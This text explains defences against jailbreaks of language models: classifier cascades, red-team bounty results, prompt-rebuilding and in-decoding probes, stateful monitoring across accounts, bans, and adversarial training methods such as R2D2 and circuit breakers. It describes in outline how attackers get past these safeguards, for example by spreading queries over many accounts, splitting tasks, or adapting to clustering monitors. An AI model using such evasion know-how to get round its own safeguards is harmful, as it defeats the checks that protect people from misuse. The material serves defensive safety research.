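Lenin and colleagues object to averaging over long windows because it can miss a harmful answer of only a few tokens. HaloGuard 2.0 stops a reply if one token's probability of harm reaches 97.5%, or if two in a row reach 70%. Whether averaging is the right choice depends on the type of harm. Detailed weapon instructions run to many tokens, so averaging loses little there, but a general-purpose guard may have to catch an answer of one or two words.

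### Is the newer design harder to break?

Cunningham and colleagues paid red-teamers to attack each design and counted high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that worked on more than five of the eight questions. The table gives a 95% confidence interval for each rate. The old design in this comparison is a rebuilt version of the separate input and output classifiers.

| Design | Vulnerabilities found | Queries | Rate per million queries | 95% interval |
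|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 10.0 to 32.0 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1.1 to 32.0 |
| First cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 2.9 to 20.5 |
| Final system with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.1 to 28.1 |

To calculate the intervals, suppose that attackers find vulnerabilities independently and at a constant rate. If the expected number is μ, the chance of finding exactly k is given by the Poisson distribution:

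e^(−μ) × μ^k / k!

The interval contains every expected count μ for which the probability of a count at least as high as the observed one, and the probability of one at least as low, are both at least 2.5%. It runs from 6.9 to 22.2 for an observed count of 13, and from 0.24 to 7.2 for a count of 2. Dividing these limits by the number of queries gives the intervals in the table.

The exchange classifier's rate was less than half the old design's, but the improvement could easily be luck. Its interval covers almost all of the old design's interval. Two rates can differ even when their intervals overlap, so it helps to compare them directly. The exchange classifier received about 25% of the queries across the two tests. If the two designs were equally strong, two or fewer of the 15 vulnerabilities would be found in it about a quarter of the time.

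Combining the three newer designs gives stronger evidence. Attackers found eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. If these designs were no better than the old one, so few would turn up by chance less than 5% of the time. But the comparison isn't exact, because the classifiers guarded different Claude models, and from the first cascade onwards Anthropic replaced half the questions, raised the top reward and gave participants sample questions with their grading criteria. The higher reward and the sample material should have helped the attackers, so the real improvement may be larger than it looks. However, one technique may lead to several reports, which would make the true intervals wider.

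Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system and found no universal jailbreak, defined here as one that gets the model to answer all eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. This result is encouraging, but it could have occurred even if the final system were no better than the old one. Red-teamers had found four such jailbreaks in 695,000 queries against the old design. At that rate, one would expect 1.1 in the 198,000 queries against the final system, with a 32% chance of finding none.

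Participants in the first cascade's bounty programme sent 569,000 queries, but none found a jailbreak that got all the programme's questions answered in as much detail as a model without safeguards would give. Cunningham and colleagues report that expert red-teamers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for the cascade, with substantial effort and automated tools. Even a large bounty programme can therefore miss attacks that more skilled people would find.

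### What a million exchanges cost

The final system flagged 0.05% of exchanges in its month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, or about 500 in a million. At the 0.38% rate measured for the Claude 3.5 Haiku classifiers of 2025, about 3,800 in a million would be flagged. The final system's probe would send about 55,000 of the million exchanges to the second stage, which would clear about 99% of them.

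However, the drop from 3,800 to 500 refusals per million exchanges exaggerates the benefit of the new design, because the higher figure came from a small sample and an earlier set of classifiers. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the old design for their comparison, it refused 730 exchanges per million in real traffic. The exchange classifier refused 380 and the first cascade 360, both fewer than the final system. The final system's clearest advantage is that it needed only an eighth of the first cascade's computation.

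Most of the 500 flags are probably false alarms, because real attempts to get help with such weapons must be rare. If ten of the million exchanges were real attempts and the system flagged all ten, the other 490 flags, or 98%, would be false alarms.

These rates apply only to a narrow kind of harm. A classifier that covered fraud, hacking, harassment and every other forbidden subject would receive many more borderline requests, and would probably have to refuse more of them to catch the same share of attacks.

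### Rebuilding a prompt to find what is hidden

DoubtProbe, the defence by Yin and colleagues, calls a general language model four times, with different instructions each time, and needs no specially trained classifier. Three of the calls form a chain. The first turns the prompt Q into a structured summary S. The second writes a new prompt Q̂ using only S. The third compares Q with Q̂ and blocks the prompt if important content is missing from Q̂.

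DoubtProbe is based on the idea that many jailbreaks scatter or disguise the harmful request so that a quick reading misses it. If the summary leaves something out, the rebuilt prompt will lack it too, and the difference from the original shows that something was hidden. The model doesn't have to work out what it was. This should fail on a jailbreak written in clear prose, because the summary and the rebuilt prompt would both keep the harmful request. A fourth call therefore checks the original prompt directly for harmful intent, and DoubtProbe blocks the prompt if either check flags it.

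With Qwen2.5-72B as both the guarded model and the defender, the average attack success rate across nine sets of prompts fell from 23.7% to 3.3%. False refusals averaged 1.9% on two sets of harmless prompts. Llama Guard 4, tested on the same prompts, allowed 8.8% of attacks and refused 5.3% of harmless requests. Llama Guard 3 blocked 83% of everyday instructions, a rate so high that the researchers' set-up may be at fault.

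The results differ sharply by type of attack.

| Attack | No defence | Rebuilding only | Direct check only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests hidden in code or ciphers | 15.2% | 0.4% | 8.7% | 0.1% |
| Automated rewording | 45.1% | 34.2% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| Shared role-play prompts | 42.8% | 42.3% | 32.6% | 24.9% |

Rebuilding works very well on requests hidden in code, but it adds nothing to the direct check on automated rewording and has almost no effect by itself on role-play prompts. In the last row, the two checks separately reduce successful attacks by 0.5 and 10.2 percentage points. A system that blocks when either check flags a problem can therefore reduce them by at most 10.7 points, but the reported drop is 17.9. Random variation between runs, or some difference in the set-up, must account for part of that drop.

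DoubtProbe added 5% to the waiting time, because its checks run while the main model writes its reply, but the researchers timed only ten different prompts. The added computation must be much larger, since every prompt requires four extra calls to a 72-billion-parameter model. When attackers could adjust their prompts based on how the defence responded, they succeeded on 4% to 22% of requests, depending on the attack.

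### Checking the reply as the model writes it

DoubtProbe checks only the prompt, but harm is often easier to recognise once the answer has begun. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) noticed in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing* that jailbroken models sometimes finish a harmful answer with a warning that it is illegal. They inferred that the model could recognise the harm while still writing the answer. Their method, SafeProbing, tests for that recognition during the reply. It uses the model's word probabilities, not a classifier on the model's activations as the name might suggest.

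At random points in the reply, the software temporarily adds the words "Note that this is" and calculates how likely the model would be to continue with "illegal and unethical". If those words consist of n tokens d_1 to d_n, the score is

L = −(1/n) Σ log P(d_i | the conversation so far, the added words and the earlier d tokens)

The system treats a low L as a sign that the warning is appropriate, and it stops the reply when L falls below 2, which corresponds to an average probability of about 14% per token. Otherwise it discards the added words and continues. The checks use a copy of the model fine-tuned on about 900 labelled examples to separate the two cases more clearly. The original model writes the reply, so the quality of ordinary answers hardly changes.

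The researchers tested seven attacks on two 7-billion-parameter models. The average share of attacks that failed to produce a harmful reply rose from 31.0% to 95.1% on Qwen2.5 and from 12.3% to 98.2% on Mistral. False refusals occurred on 18 of XSTest's 250 safe prompts with Qwen and 11 with Mistral. Most of the protection did not require the additional fine-tuning, which suggests that the models could already recognise harm.

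Timing made a large difference on Qwen. Against one attack, a single check at the end of the reply raised the share of failed attacks only from 26.7% to 28.8%, while checking at 5% of the tokens raised it to 93.1%. A check at the end can miss a harmful answer that closes with harmless remarks, because the warning no longer fits after them. Checking at 5% of the tokens made replies 12% slower, and checking at 20%, the rate used in the main tests, made them 48% slower.

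A simpler method, asking the model to evaluate its own finished reply, stopped 80.1% of attacks on Qwen and 93.6% on Mistral, so SafeProbing's advantage is substantial on Qwen but small on Mistral. SafeProbing also did less well on some other models. One attack that disguises the request still succeeded 25% of the time on Llama 3.1, 31% on Qwen3 and 39% on GLM-4. All of these tests were static and used Llama Guard 3 as the judge.

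DoubtProbe and SafeProbing were tested against the automated rewording attack from *Twenty Queries*. DoubtProbe cut the attack's success rate from 45.1% to 4.9%, and SafeProbing cut it from 51.0% to 9.4%. The models, prompts and judges differed, so the figures don't show which defence is better. DoubtProbe works with a model that a company can reach only through text, while SafeProbing needs the model's weights to train the copy and its word probabilities to run the checks. A provider with that access could also use a linear probe, which needs far less computation.

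## Can providers recognise reworded attacks and repeated attempts?

Providers often know which jailbreaks have worked before and what else an account has sent. A classifier that judges one exchange at a time uses neither, but both can help against reworded prompts, because attackers reuse known techniques and usually need several tries.

### Searching for paraphrases of known attacks

Rewording easily defeats a list of banned phrases, so a provider has to compare meanings. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, and its training places texts with similar meanings close together. The usual measure of closeness between two embeddings a and b is cosine similarity:

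(a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of matching numbers, and |a| is the length of a. For the toy embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3), the similarity is 24/(5 × 5) = 0.96, close to the maximum of 1. A provider can store the embeddings of known jailbreaks and find those closest to each new prompt's embedding. Unlike the paraphrasing defences, this leaves the prompt unchanged.

Reworded attacks are hard to recognise from embeddings because an embedding reflects a prompt's subject as well as its technique. Two prompts with the same role-play framing may have distant embeddings if one is about malware and the other is about poisons. The malware prompt may be closer to a security engineer's harmless question about malware than to the poisons prompt. A provider therefore needs examples of each technique on many subjects, but a newly discovered jailbreak supplies only one or two.

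Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, proposed using a language model to write more examples of a newly found jailbreak. They argued that determined attackers had quickly broken even the best fixed defences, so developers should also learn to block new jailbreaks soon after first seeing them. They tested this on six kinds of prompt-only attack, including the rewording attack from *Twenty Queries*. For each kind, they gave a language model a successful example and asked it to write similar prompts for other harmful requests, 1,000 attempts in all. They then fine-tuned an input classifier, Llama Guard 2, on these prompts and an equal number of harmless ones.

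With one example of each kind of attack, the updated classifier cut the average success rate by 99.6% on new prompts of the same kinds and by 93.6% on unfamiliar variants. These are relative reductions, so an average success rate of 50% would fall to 0.2% and 3.2% respectively. Much of the gain came from the generated prompts. When the researchers trained the classifier only on repeated copies of the original examples, attacks succeeded 12% of the time across both test sets, compared with 1.3% when they used the full set of generated prompts.

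Peng and colleagues also tried filters that need less computation. Text patterns written by a language model cut the success of familiar attacks more than fifteenfold after the model saw one example, but they did much worse on unfamiliar variants. A simple classifier that used only embeddings also did much worse on those variants. Similarity search held up better as an aid to a guard model, which received the five nearest known jailbreaks as examples before it judged the prompt.

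Fine-tuning the classifier only slightly increased refusals of harmless prompts. The increase may be larger on other prompts, because the harmless test prompts came from the same collection as the harmless training prompts. Updating a filter can cause more noticeable problems in practice. Anthropic says the new classifier it introduced when it redeployed Claude Fable 5 flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

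Rapid response can't help until someone notices the new jailbreak. Peng and colleagues assumed that a provider could recognise a harmful reply soon after sending it, but this is harder when the attacker uses the jailbreak only a few times. They also note that the approach suits misuse that takes many exchanges, because a patch comes too late if a single reply does serious damage. The tests were also static, so the 93.6% doesn't measure resistance to someone who keeps probing the updated filter. *From static to adaptive* (2025) proposes a guard made of several models with a memory modelled on the immune system. If such a memory can take in a new attack without retraining, it would shorten the wait for a patch.

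### Detecting the search itself

A provider may be able to catch an attacker before any jailbreak works by noticing the failed attempts. This idea came from research on image classifiers. Tiny changes to a picture can fool a classifier, and an attacker without access to its weights finds those changes by sending many slightly altered copies of one image. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) proposed looking for the series of copies instead of judging each image alone. The method is "stateful" because the system keeps a record of past queries.

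Their system stores an embedding E of every image that an account sends. For a new image x, it calculates the average distance to the 50 nearest stored images:

d(x) = (1/50) Σ |E(x) − E(x_i)|

If d(x) is below a threshold, the provider cancels the account. The researchers set the threshold so that only 0.1% of ordinary images would trigger it.

They tested two attacks, which needed 14,720 and 325,200 queries on average. Both eventually fooled the classifier, but they set off 288 and 6,377 detections. That is about one detection every 51 queries, nearly the maximum rate, because the system needs 50 stored images for comparison and clears its record after each detection. An attacker would have to open a new account after each one. But a later paper, *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023), compared several defences of this type and concluded that they were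 not yet secure.

If the system detected an attacker once every 51 queries, someone who sent 200,000 near-copies of a prompt in search of a jailbreak would lose about 3,900 accounts. Someone who sent only twenty prompts would lose none, because the system needs 50 earlier prompts to compare against.

Comparing fewer prompts only partly solves this. Near-copies share almost all their words, and few people send thousands of them. But an attacker who puts the same request in a different role or story each time may produce twenty prompts that resemble one another no more than a student's twenty questions about one topic. Even long runs of similar queries can be innocent. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) gives the example of stills from a security camera.

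### Counting suspicious prompts

Twenty reworded prompts all still ask for forbidden help. Suppose a classifier flags each one with a probability of 30%, independently of the others. This classifier is far too weak to stop the attack, but it has a 96% chance of flagging at least three of the twenty prompts. A provider that reviews any account with three flags would usually notice the attacker, though perhaps after one of the prompts had worked.

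The same rule would catch many harmless users. Anthropic's latest classifiers flagged 0.05% of exchanges, and most of those flags were probably false alarms. At that rate, a harmless user with 2,000 exchanges would have one flag on average, and about 8% of such users would have three or more. Repeated flags are therefore a better reason to review an account than to ban it automatically.

In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) replaced the count with a second judgement, made by a language model. Their defence keeps up to 30 of the most suspicious prompts from a user's history of up to 400, and the model decides whether together they point to misuse. The defence targets attackers who split a harmful task into innocent-looking questions, which are harder to recognise than ordinary jailbreaks.

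The researchers used AUC to measure how well the defence ranked users. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. Adding the stored prompts raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.86 with a large Llama 3 model, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 with a smaller model fine-tuned for the task. Keeping the most suspicious prompts worked better than keeping the most recent ones, because harmless prompts couldn't displace the evidence in the record. Still, false flags rose considerably when harmful prompts made up only a small part of a user's history.

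### Looking across accounts

All these methods assume that the attacker keeps using one account. *Blacklight* (2020) criticised the original image detector on this point, because an attacker with enough accounts could carry on after each ban. Chen and colleagues had anticipated the problem and measured their defence by the number of accounts an attack would use up. By that measure, the protection depends on how hard it is to open a new account, which might require a valid credit card or phone number. A short attack uses up few accounts, however hard they are to open. If an attacker spreads twenty prompts over ten accounts, each account sends only two, too few to reach a threshold of three flags.

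Providers can instead compare prompts from all users. *TwinGate* (2026) does this without any account data. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a monitor that groups similar activity from different accounts into clusters. An ordinary monitor first scores each request. If the score is high, or the cluster has accumulated enough suspicious activity, a language model reads the most suspicious examples together. This last step is rare, so about 99% of traffic has no noticeable delay.

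The monitor is mainly meant to catch cyberattacks split among many accounts. With 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, it caught 65.8% of attacks, compared with 55% for an ordinary monitor with the same false-flag rate. Its advantage was larger when there was less harmless traffic, so it might be smaller on a real service, where nearly all traffic is harmless. The monitor wrongly flagged 1.47% of harmless conversations, or almost 15,000 in every million.

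The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, which the researchers hadn't expected. Six red-teamers attacked successive versions for two months, using 1,159 user IDs and full knowledge of how the monitor worked. They tended to reuse variants of the same jailbreak after switching IDs, and the monitor flagged their requests more often as related activity built up across sessions. Comparing accounts should help most in this situation, because a person's failed attempts can be used to detect their next attempt from a new account.

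### Automated search and its limits

*Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, a February 2026 report from the UK's AI Security Institute, found that an automated search that could only send prompts could produce universal jailbreaks against classifiers deployed by Anthropic and OpenAI. Because the search took hundreds of thousands of queries, the institute recommends monitoring for suspicious patterns across traffic as well as improving the classifiers. The companies had exempted the test accounts from bans, and repeated flags would probably have got an ordinary account banned long before the search finished. Both companies have since built specific countermeasures.

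In *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking*, Sabolić, Basani and colleagues (2026) tested how well monitoring across queries works, using a monitor adapted from Brown and colleagues (2026). An ordinary classifier judges each prompt, and the system adds the prompt to the nearest cluster if its cosine similarity to that cluster is at least 0.6. Once a cluster has five prompts, a second language model reads a sample of them. If it judges the group to be an attack, the system blocks every later prompt that falls in that cluster, whoever sends it.

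On 35 harmful requests, this cut the success rate of the institute's automated search from 77% to zero, and that of the *Twenty Queries* rewording attack from 80% to 9%. An attack counted as successful if it got a request past the classifier, and nobody checked whether a model would then have answered it. The rewording attack could use up to 9,600 queries per request, so the result is weak evidence about an attacker who needs only twenty. A cluster of five is small enough to catch some short attacks, if five of the prompts are similar enough and none has worked by then.

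Attackers who adapted to the monitoring succeeded on up to 100% of requests. The defence also blocked 3.5% of harmless prompts, ten times as many as the classifier alone. The researchers used public chat collections, so the rate on a real service may differ, but most providers would find one this high unacceptable. Blocking whole clusters also lets an attacker deliberately cause other people's harmless prompts to be refused. In one test, hostile queries amounting to 0.1% of traffic roughly doubled the share of harmless prompts blocked.

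There is also a theoretical limit on what a provider can learn from traffic. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies attackers who split a task into permissible requests and send them from accounts that the provider can't connect. Suppose three accounts each ask for one piece of a program. They may belong to three honest programmers or to one attacker who will assemble the pieces. The provider sees the same traffic in both cases, so it can't distinguish them without further information.

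Sun and colleagues tested ten defences, allowing each to refuse at most 1% of harmless requests for the same pieces and 0.5% of unrelated ones. None stopped the attacks within those limits. Jailbreaks should be easier to detect than these attacks, because the prompt contains the harmful request, however well disguised. But the result explains why providers want to know which accounts belong to the same person.

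### Limits, bans and identity checks

Rate limits, which cap how many prompts an account can send in a given time, mainly hinder large searches. At 500 prompts a day, a search of 200,000 prompts would take one account 400 days. The attacker would have to spread the search over many accounts, which would be more expensive and easier to notice.

Providers can also stop short attacks by banning accounts. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* says the company investigates patterns of violations and may act against the accounts involved, and its *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists repeated violations among the reasons for a ban. According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), the company banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, after reporting 1.45 million for the previous six months. These totals cover every kind of breach, including use from unsupported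 countries, so the eightfold rise doesn't show that jailbreaking increased or that detection improved.

A ban does little to stop a user who can quickly open another account. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* says that trained staff review the accounts its automated systems flag. The AI Brief's summary of the post says that OpenAI may also ban a user's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones.

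A provider can also decide who gets access before any misuse occurs. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced that only a group of testers would initially be able to use the model's most advanced cybersecurity capabilities. Restricting access protects against short attacks as well as long ones, because people without access can't make even one attempt. It is practical only for specialised work, where most users lose nothing by being excluded.

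### Wrongful bans and privacy

A wrongful ban does more harm than a false refusal, because the user loses the whole service. Anthropic received 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026 and overturned 42,000 bans, or about 11% of appeals and 0.4% of all bans. If wrongful bans were as common among people who didn't appeal, there would have been about 1.2 million wrongful bans. The real number is probably much lower, since people with a good case are more likely to appeal, but the published figures aren't enough to confirm this.

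Human review can prevent some of these mistakes, but it lets employees read private conversations. OpenAI says that its reviewers have limited access to user information and must keep it confidential. Monitoring across accounts intrudes more on privacy, because the provider has to retain and compare prompts from all users, nearly all of whom have done nothing wrong. Storing embeddings instead of full text reduces the exposure, but reviewers still need to read the prompts to decide whether a cluster is an attack.

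In *CorrectGuard*, Faulkner and Akpinar (2026) point out that some services' privacy rules forbid people, and sometimes other models, from inspecting what users write, so the provider often can't measure how well its filters work. They trained models to predict when a filter had made a mistake, including versions that saw only a privacy-preserving fingerprint of each prompt. The best method improved accuracy by up to 25 percentage points, but results varied sharply between filters and types of data.

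Identity checks would reduce the need to compare everyone's prompts, because a provider could rely more on each person's own history. But they would end anonymous use and shut out people who lack the right documents or don't want to hand them over. Sun and colleagues acknowledge this loss of access and privacy. Identity checks are easier to justify for dangerous capabilities that few people need than for an ordinary chatbot.

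## Does training on attacks make a model robust?

Filters, classifiers and account checks operate outside the model and leave its weaknesses in place. Adversarial training is meant to remove them. The method comes from image recognition, where researchers train a classifier on pictures they have altered slightly to fool it.

### The training problem

Adversarial training consists of two nested searches. The inner search looks for the attack that works best on the current model, and the outer search adjusts the model's weights θ so that even this attack fails. Let x be a harmful request and T(x) the set of changes δ that an attacker may make to it. The developer chooses θ to minimise

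average over x of [ max over δ in T(x) of L(θ, x + δ) ] + λ × U(θ)

Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, use a loss of the form

L = log P(harmful answer | x + δ) − log P(refusal | x + δ)

Training lowers L by making the harmful answer less likely and the refusal more likely. In practice, the inner search simply looks for the change that makes the harmful answer most likely. The term U measures how badly the model answers ordinary prompts, and λ sets its weight in the loss. Without U or a substitute, the model could minimise the loss by refusing everything.

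For images, T(x) is naturally defined as every picture within a small distance of x, and a cat is still recognisable after a change that small. Pixel values also vary continuously, so an attacker can calculate which direction of change does the most damage and take a small step that way.

Text has neither advantage. Tokens are discrete, so the inner search has to try combinations of them. If an attacker may add 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000, there are about 10^90 possible additions. T(x) also has no obvious boundary, because an attacker can completely reword a request and still want the same answer. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) conclude in *HarmBench* that the two kinds of training have different aims. Training on altered images makes a classifier's output less sensitive to small changes, while training on jailbreaks restricts what a language model will write.

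The inner search is also slow. Mazeika and colleagues needed 20 minutes to compute one GCG attack on a 7-billion-parameter model, and adversarial training requires thousands of attacks.

### Training on a fixed collection of jailbreaks

The approach that needs the least compute skips the inner search for new attacks. The developer collects existing jailbreaks and fine-tunes the model to refuse them, which can fix a known weakness. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, found that refusal often didn't carry over to requests in the past tense, but that fine-tuning on past-tense examples could correct this. Refusal carried over better between languages. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that this is because models represent the same idea similarly in different languages, but have to represent different tenses differently.

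In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) measured how far the benefit of training on a fixed collection of attacks spreads. Their models soon gave almost no harmful replies to the training attacks. But on WildJailbreak's test set of disguised harmful requests, Qwen2.5-14B's rate of harmful replies fell only from 74.2% to 50.5%.

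False refusals on XSTest didn't rise. General ability depended on whether the researchers mixed ordinary conversations into the training. A judge preferred the original model's answers over GPT-4o's in 36.9% of comparisons. This fell to 35.5% after training that included ordinary conversations and to 22.5% after training that didn't.

### R2D2: refreshing the attacks during training

The attacks in a fixed collection were made against an earlier version of the model. R2D2, a method from Mazeika and colleagues, keeps its attacks up to date by updating a pool of 180 during training. At each training step, it draws eight attacks from the pool, improves each with five rounds of GCG against the current model, and trains the model to refuse the results. Every 50 steps, it resets a fifth of the pool to keep the attacks varied. The model also trains on ordinary conversations throughout.

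The 500 steps took 16 hours on eight processors, or 128 processor-hours. Computing all 4,000 attacks from scratch would have taken about 1,300.

R2D2 worked very well against GCG, the attack it trained on. GCG succeeded on 5.9% of requests to the R2D2 model, a version of Mistral 7B, compared with 31.8% for the 7B Llama 2 chat model. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) later compared the R2D2 model with an ordinary chat version of Mistral on a wider range of attacks.

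| Attack | Ordinary Mistral | Mistral with R2D2 |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 88.7% | 7.8% |
| Hand-written jailbreaks | 77.4% | 14.2% |
| Hand-written jailbreaks, refined by computer | 93.4% | 21.1% |
| Rewording attack from *Twenty Queries* | 69.5% | 59.9% |
| Rewordings found by attacking another model | 85.8% | 68.7% |
| None (plain request) | 57.8% | 16.5% |

The protection carried over to hand-written jailbreaks but hardly at all to automated rewording. The two models also had different ordinary fine-tuning, so R2D2 may not explain all of these differences. Mazeika and colleagues noticed the same weakness and suggested training on several different kinds of attack.

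R2D2 scored 6.0 out of 10 on a test of conversational ability, while ordinary Mistral scored 6.5 in one study and 7.6 in the other. More seriously, Xhonneux and colleagues found that the model's refusals depended partly on a request's grammar. It refused harmless requests, such as a command to tell a story, if they were phrased like the harmful requests in its training, and it could answer harmful requests that were phrased differently. Common tests of knowledge don't reveal this, because researchers usually run them without the chat format in which the model learned to refuse.

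### Perturbing embeddings and activations

A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, the token's embedding, before doing anything else with it. Xhonneux and colleagues made the inner search much faster by attacking these numbers instead of the text. If E(v_i) is the embedding of token i, the search replaces it with

E(v_i) + δ_i, where |δ_i| ≤ ε

The altered embedding usually matches no real token, so nobody could type the attack. But embeddings vary continuously, so the software can improve an attack step by step, as it can when attacking an image model. The researchers used ten steps and capped each change at 5% to 10% of an average embedding's size. Each attack took 20 passes through the model, compared with 2,570 for R2D2, and the whole training took at least 299 times fewer passes than R2D2's.

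Real attackers can only send text, so Xhonneux and colleagues used 40 harmful requests to test whether the protection carried over to text attacks. On Zephyr, which shares a base model with R2D2, the rewording attack succeeded 10% of the time, compared with 40% on R2D2. The attack still succeeded often on Mistral and on Phi-3, another small open model. A second version of the training replaces the ordinary conversations with a penalty for drifting from the original model. With it, no attack in the main tests succeeded on Phi-3, though zero successes in 40 requests is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7%.

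These models refused far fewer harmless commands than R2D2 did. Repeating the fine-tuning on Gemma without the attacks gave no protection, so the benefit didn't come simply from more practice at refusing.

*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) offers a mathematical explanation based on a simplified transformer. The paper's upper bound on the model's error under attacks on the actual input falls as training allows larger changes. Intuitively, a model that resists every change within some distance also resists any real token within that distance. A reworded request may fall well outside it, because most of the tokens are different. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes one response, called MixAT, which adds some real token-level attacks to the training with little extra computation.

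Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, applied the attack to activations deeper in the network. They reasoned that later layers represent a prompt more abstractly, so training against changes there might do more to remove the harmful behaviour itself. Their method searches for changes to the activations at four layers, only at the positions of the prompt's tokens, that make a particular harmful answer more likely. They combined these with changes to the embeddings.

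| Llama 3 8B | Rewording attack | GCG | Start of a harmful answer supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8.9% | 19.7% | 48.8% |
| Ordinary refusal training | 14.3% | 3.9% | 13.5% |
| Latent adversarial training | 3.3% | 0.9% | 6.8% |

Ordinary refusal training helped against GCG but seems to have made the model slightly easier to jailbreak by rewording. Latent adversarial training helped against both. The attacks' true success rates may be even lower, because the researchers estimated that, for some attacks, most of the successes their judge reported were false alarms. The model's score on a general knowledge test fell from 63.8% to 61.3%.

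Evidence about false refusals conflicts sharply. Sheshadri and colleagues' model answered 99.8% of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. When Liu and colleagues tested the method on the slightly newer Llama 3.1, the share of XSTest's harmless prompts that the model answered fell from 92.4% to 0.4%. On a Qwen model, it fell from 94.8% to 55.2%. The two test sets are similar, so the choice of test seems unlikely to explain such a large gap. The method may need careful tuning for each model. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) presents a version that doesn't steer towards a chosen harmful answer. This version avoided excessive refusals in the paper's own tests.

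### Circuit breakers

Zou and colleagues' method, called circuit breakers, trains a model so that its internal processing breaks down when the model begins to write a harmful answer. The training involves no search for attacks. It focuses on answers because, they argue, a developer can't list every prompt that might produce a harmful answer but can collect a representative set of harmful answers.

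Let r be the original model's activations on some text, and r′ those of the model in training. On harmful text, training minimises

max(0, cos(r, r′))

where cos is the cosine similarity. This loss reaches zero when the new activations are at right angles to the old ones, or further away. The model then tends to produce incoherent text instead of the harmful answer. On ordinary text, training minimises the distance |r − r′|, which preserves the model's usual behaviour. Training begins with all the weight on the first loss and gradually shifts it until the two count equally.

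Llama 3 already refused most harmful requests, so a harmful request might not activate whatever produces harmful answers. The researchers therefore added a step for this model: they removed the requests from some of the training examples and left only the answers.

Across nine attacks and a set of plain requests, the average rate of harmful replies fell from 76.7% to 9.8% on Mistral, compared with 31.7% for R2D2. On Llama 3, it fell from 38.1% to 3.8%. The protection extended to meaning-level attacks, though less completely. The rewording attack's success rate fell from 69.5% to 23.3% on Mistral and from 18.7% to 7.5% on Llama 3.

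Conversational ability fell by less than 1%. In a sample of real chatbot conversations, refusals rose from 2.0% to 3.4% on Mistral and from 2.2% to 6.2% on Llama 3. Ordinary users of Llama 3 would therefore be refused almost three times as often, which the ability scores don't reflect.

The method still depends on what the training data covers. When the researchers trained the model on a single category of harm, it resisted requests in that category well, but its resistance in other categories depended on how similar they were to the one used in training. Training on broad categories, such as illegal activities, gave wider protection than training on narrow ones, such as cybercrime.

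Other teams' tests of circuit breakers gave mixed results. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko measured a large benefit on Llama 3, but Liu and colleagues found almost no benefit on Qwen2.5-7B, where the rate of harmful replies to one set of disguised requests fell only from 30.3% to 29.7%. Zou and colleagues used existing attacks in their tests, and researchers who later adapted attacks to circuit breakers got past the defense far more often.

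### Training attacker and defender together

In a growing number of methods, a language model writes the attacks and learns from the results. This attacker receives a harmful or harmless request and rewrites it. The defending model sees only the rewritten request and replies, and a judge scores the exchange. The defender is rewarded for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, so it can't score well by refusing everything.

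In Liu and colleagues' method, Self-RedTeam, one model plays both attacker and defender. On the main scores, the attacker loses whatever the defender gains. The researchers prove that in an idealised version of this game, no prompt would produce a reply that the judge considers harmful once the two sides reach equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing its strategy. The proof assumes that a bare refusal always scores zero. If the defender's reply to some prompt scored below zero, as a harmful reply would, the defender could do better by refusing.

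This guarantee depends on the judge's accuracy, and real training may not reach an equilibrium. After training, the rewording attack still succeeded on 10.8% of requests to Qwen2.5-14B, down from 21.8%. The model answered slightly fewer of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts (96.9%, down from 99.2%), and its general answers were about as good as before. For Llama 3.1, however, the share of answers that a judge preferred to GPT-4o's fell from 24.7% to 21.4%.

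Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, object to using one model as both attacker and defender, because a model that can write good attacks is itself unsafe. Their method, AdvGame, trains two separate models. It also changes the attacker's goal, rewarding it when the defender answers a harmful request or refuses a harmless one. An attacker rewarded for any bad reply could win by making the defender produce gibberish. The judge compares two replies and picks the better one, which language models do more reliably than scoring a single reply.

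The researchers ran three attacks directly against each trained model.

| Model | Training | Rewording attack | Rewording with a branching search | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Original | 45.0% | 48.8% | 61.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Self-RedTeam | 37.2% | 40.3% | 23.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | AdvGame | 7.2% | 10.0% | 25.3% |
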